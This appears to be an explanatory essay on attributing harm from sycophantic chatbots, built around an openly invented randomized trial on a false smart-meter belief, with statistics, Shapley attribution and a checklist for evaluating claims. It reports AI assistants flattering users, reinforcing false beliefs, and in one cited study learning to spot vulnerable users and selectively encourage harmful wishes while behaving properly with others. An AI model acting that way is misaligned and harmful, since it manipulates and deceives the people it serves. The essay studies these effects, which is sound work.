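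One of the suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had made Mathias believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. He said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. The logs can show whether Mathias or ChatGPT used those words first and how each responded to the other, but not what Mathias would have come to believe if he had taken the same thoughts to a teacher, a priest or a less agreeable chatbot.

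## A worked attribution for an assistant

None of the experiments on sycophantic assistants compared a deployed assistant with the same model trained without a reward for users' approval. The trial below makes that comparison. The trial and all its results are invented so that readers can follow one claim from the question to the sentence that reports the answer.

### The question and the four groups

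A regulator hears that an assistant is spreading the false belief that smart electricity meters cause memory loss. The company replies that users already hold the belief and like an assistant that takes them seriously. The regulator wants to know how much of the belief comes from the approval signal, a reward in training for replies that users rate highly.

Researchers recruit 40,000 adults who have never used the assistant and randomly assign 10,000 to each of four groups. At the start, 7% of each group hold the belief. Everyone does an exercise in which they read replies in several styles, choose how much agreement they want, and reconsider the choice a few days later. Because everyone does this, the exercise can't explain a difference between groups. Only one group then gets the styles its members chose. Eight weeks later, the researchers ask everyone about smart meters again.

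| Group | Share who hold the false belief |
| --- | --- |
| No access to the assistant | 12% |
| Same model, trained without the approval signal | 8% |
| That model, in the style each user chose after reflection | 9% |
| Deployed assistant | 11% |

The researchers also have to keep the groups apart, since people who talk to each other can pass the belief on. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a trial of a medical chatbot, shows one way to check for such spread. Its researchers randomized doctors first and then the patients of one set of doctors. This gave them two groups of patients without the chatbot, one whose doctors also saw chatbot users and one whose doctors did not. A difference between those groups would suggest that the chatbot's effects had spread through the doctors.

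### What the trial finds

Four groups allow six comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployed minus no assistant | −1 | −1.9 to −0.1 |
| Deployed minus no approval signal | +3 | 2.2 to 3.8 |
| Deployed minus chosen style | +2 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| Chosen style minus no approval signal | +1 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| No approval signal minus no assistant | −4 | −4.8 to −3.2 |
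| Chosen style minus no assistant | −3 | −3.8 to −2.2 |

For every 10,000 new users, banning the assistant would result in about 100 more believers by the eighth week, while retraining it without the signal would result in about 300 fewer.

The margin of error for the 3-point difference is

1.96 × √[(0.11 × 0.89 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 10,000] = 0.008, or 0.8 points

The 3-point result is therefore secure, but the two 1-point results are weaker. If the deployed assistant had no effect compared with no assistant, chance would produce a gap of at least 1 point about 3% of the time. The figure is about 1% for the comparison between the chosen style and the version without the signal. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which neither result meets.

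Making six comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials* finds no consensus on whether researchers should correct for this. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by six. Both 1-point results would fail that test too, so the researchers should call them suggestive.

The total effect of the deployed assistant can now be split by the chain of differences used earlier for feeds:

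−1 = −4 + 1 + 2

The −4 is the effect of having the assistant without the approval signal. The +1 is the effect of giving users the style they knowingly choose, and the remaining +2 is the effect of the objective. Dividing by the total of −1 would attribute −200% of the effect to the objective, so the effects should be reported in points rather than percentages.

The +1 depends on how the researchers let people choose. Most participants in an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues picked the sycophantic assistant, but they had exchanged only three turns with each version. Suppose a choice this quick led people to a more flattering style, and 10.5% of the third group ended up with the false belief. The split would become −4, +2.5 and +0.5, so most of the 3 points would be attributed to the users instead of the company's objective, even though the deployed assistant had not changed.

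### What the approval signal does and doesn't cover

A model trained without the approval signal may still be sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. The models learned from example answers before preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

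*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found two behaviours with different origins. Every model tested gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the question, even before any training as an assistant. Dropping a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every version trained further.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes more of the sycophancy to preference training. It gives a mathematical account, assuming unlimited data and exact optimization, of how a model learns and amplifies raters' preference for agreement. The tests on open models are better evidence of what happened in those models, but they may be a poor guide to a commercial assistant tuned on its own users' ratings.

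In the invented trial, the 3 points measure the harm from the approval signal and exclude harm from any sycophancy the model learned earlier. If a fifth group used an impartial assistant and ended at 6%, the deployed assistant would be 5 points worse than the impartial one, and removing the signal would eliminate only 3 of those points.

Three points in eight weeks may also be optimistic as a planning figure. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 SD, equivalent to 1 point on a yes-or-no question. One openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by the equivalent of 21 points. A sycophantic assistant supports people's views instead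 of opposing them, so its effect could differ, but any assistant has few chances to change minds on a topic that rarely comes up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference at the 5% significance level, the trial would need about 12,000 to 16,000 people per group, depending on which groups it compared.

### How the conclusion could change

Suppose the researchers can run only one comparison group. They would report that the product reduces false belief by 1 percentage point if they chose the no-assistant group, but that the deployed version increases it by 3 points if they chose the group that had no approval signal. If they have only the deployed group, they can report that 11% of users hold the belief, or that the share rose from 7%. Neither figure measures harm, because the belief spread even more among people without the assistant.

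A trial on existing users would give yet another answer. Suppose researchers recruit people who have used the deployed assistant for a year, 11% of whom already hold the belief. They leave some on it, switch others to the version without the signal, and remove the rest's access. After eight weeks, the shares holding the belief are 11%, 10% and 11%. The signal now seems to add 1 point instead of 3, and the product seems to have no effect, because people keep beliefs they formed earlier, as in the experiments that switched off a feed's ranking.

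Existing users are also the ones who stayed. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* describes how a group of long-term users of a treatment leaves out people who were harmed early, a problem called depletion of susceptibles, and warns that the direction of such biases is hard to predict. *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* gives an example from dentistry. An analysis that included existing users suggested that thiazide drugs promote tooth decay, but the apparent harm vanished when researchers looked only at new users.

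The average can also hide a small subgroup that gets much worse. Suppose a questionnaire at sign-up identifies 500 people in each group who are unusually easy to persuade.

| | No assistant | Deployed assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easily persuaded (500) | 100 believers (20%) | 225 believers (45%) |
| Everyone else (9,500) | 1,100 believers (11.6%) | 875 believers (9.2%) |
| Total (10,000) | 1,200 believers (12%) | 1,100 believers (11%) |

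The total still falls by 1 point, but the easily persuaded are 25 points worse off.

Even without the questionnaire, the trial limits how many users the deployed assistant could have made worse off. The limits are the bounds on the probability of necessity multiplied by the share of users who hold the belief, and Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that the totals alone allow no tighter ones. Between 0% and 11% of all users got the false belief from the deployed assistant and would have avoided it with no assistant. Compared with the version without the signal, the range is 3% to 11%. The questionnaire raises the first lower limit from 0% to 1.25%, because a rise of 25 percentage points among 5% of users means that at least 1.25% of all users were made worse off.

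Training on user feedback could produce this pattern. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom approved of harmful advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognize them from cues in their background and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users may leave fainter cues, but a trial should still recruit enough people from vulnerable groups chosen in advance. If researchers search through dozens of groups afterwards, they will probably find one that looks harmed just by chance.

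Finally, the split depends on the order in which the two factors are added. The original split added users' chosen style first (8% to 9%) and then the approval signal (9% to 11%). To reverse the order, the researchers need a fifth group that gets the deployed assistant in the style each user chose. Suppose 11% of this group hold the belief, because the deployed assistant already agrees with users as much as they asked.

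| Order | Charged to users' choice | Charged to the approval signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen style first | 1 | 2 |
| Approval signal first | 0 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Both orders account for the same 3 points. Investment analysts have the same problem when they divide a portfolio's return among several decisions, and *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an example in which whichever decision comes first gets all the credit. The last row shows the Shapley value, which averages over every order. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends it for explaining why two forecasts differ, because it preserves the total and doesn't depend on an arbitrary order.

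The average is a reasonable convention for dividing a bill, but it doesn't predict the result of any change the company could make. Removing the signal from the assistant as shipped would reduce false belief by 3 points, not 2.5. If the fifth group had ended at 10%, the chosen style would have raised false belief in one model and lowered it in the other, and no single number would describe the effect of users' choices. The regulator should therefore see the results for both orders.

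### Writing the finding

Medical researchers use the word "estimand" for an exact description of the effect they want to measure. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* lists five parts: the population, the treatments compared, the outcome, the way of summarizing the difference, and the handling of later events such as people stopping or switching treatment. The *Principles and Guidelines* for AI trials offer a similar template that adds the study period and the limits of the claim. A report of the main finding could read:

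> Adults who had never used the assistant were assigned eight weeks' access to either the deployed version or the same model trained without the approval signal. Access to the deployed version raised the share who believed that smart meters cause memory loss to 11%, compared with 8% for the other model, a difference of 3 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 3.8). These figures count everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they used the assistant.

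The next sentence should give the other baseline: compared with no access, the deployed version lowered the share by 1 point (0.1 to 1.9).

Counting everyone is hard because some people drop out. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people with an assistant did not complete every session, and 10% of those without one did not complete both surveys. Suppose 16% of the deployed group skip the final survey, and the 11% describes only those who answer. If 20% of the missing people hold the false belief, the share for the whole group is 12.4%, and the advantage over no assistant may have disappeared.

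The finding also isn't enough to decide an individual believer's case. The bounds on the probability of necessity show only that a particular believer in the deployed group would have had between a 27% and a 100% chance of avoiding the belief without the approval signal. If the baseline is no assistant, the range is 0% to 100%.

### Checking someone else's claim

The same questions apply to a company's press release, a campaigner's report or an expert's testimony. Strength on one point doesn't make up for weakness on another. For example, a huge randomized trial with the wrong baseline still measures the wrong effect.

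| What to check | Sign of an error |
| --- | --- |
| What is the alternative? | The claim says "causes" or "reduces" but never "compared with" |
| Does the alternative fit the claim? | A claim about training rests on a comparison with no assistant, or with the previous version |
| Had participants used the system before? | The study recruited "active users" and describes the result as the effect of using the product |
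| Did the control group stay untouched? | Nobody asked whether its members used the assistant, or a rival, anyway |
| Does the outcome measure harm? | Ratings, return visits or time spent stand in for beliefs or health |
| How did the researchers measure what users want? | They used the same clicks or ratings that the system learns from |
| Who is missing from the figures? | The percentages cover only people who finished, or only regular users |
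| Which version did people use? | The report names a product but gives no model version or dates |
| How uncertain is the result? | "No effect" appears without an interval |
| Could a small group be worse off? | "Safe for users" rests on an average, or a harmed group first appears in the results |
| How did the analyst divide responsibility? | Users and the company get percentages that add up to 100, with no mention of order |
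| How far does the claim reach? | Eight weeks become "long-term", or a rate among thousands becomes a verdict on one person |
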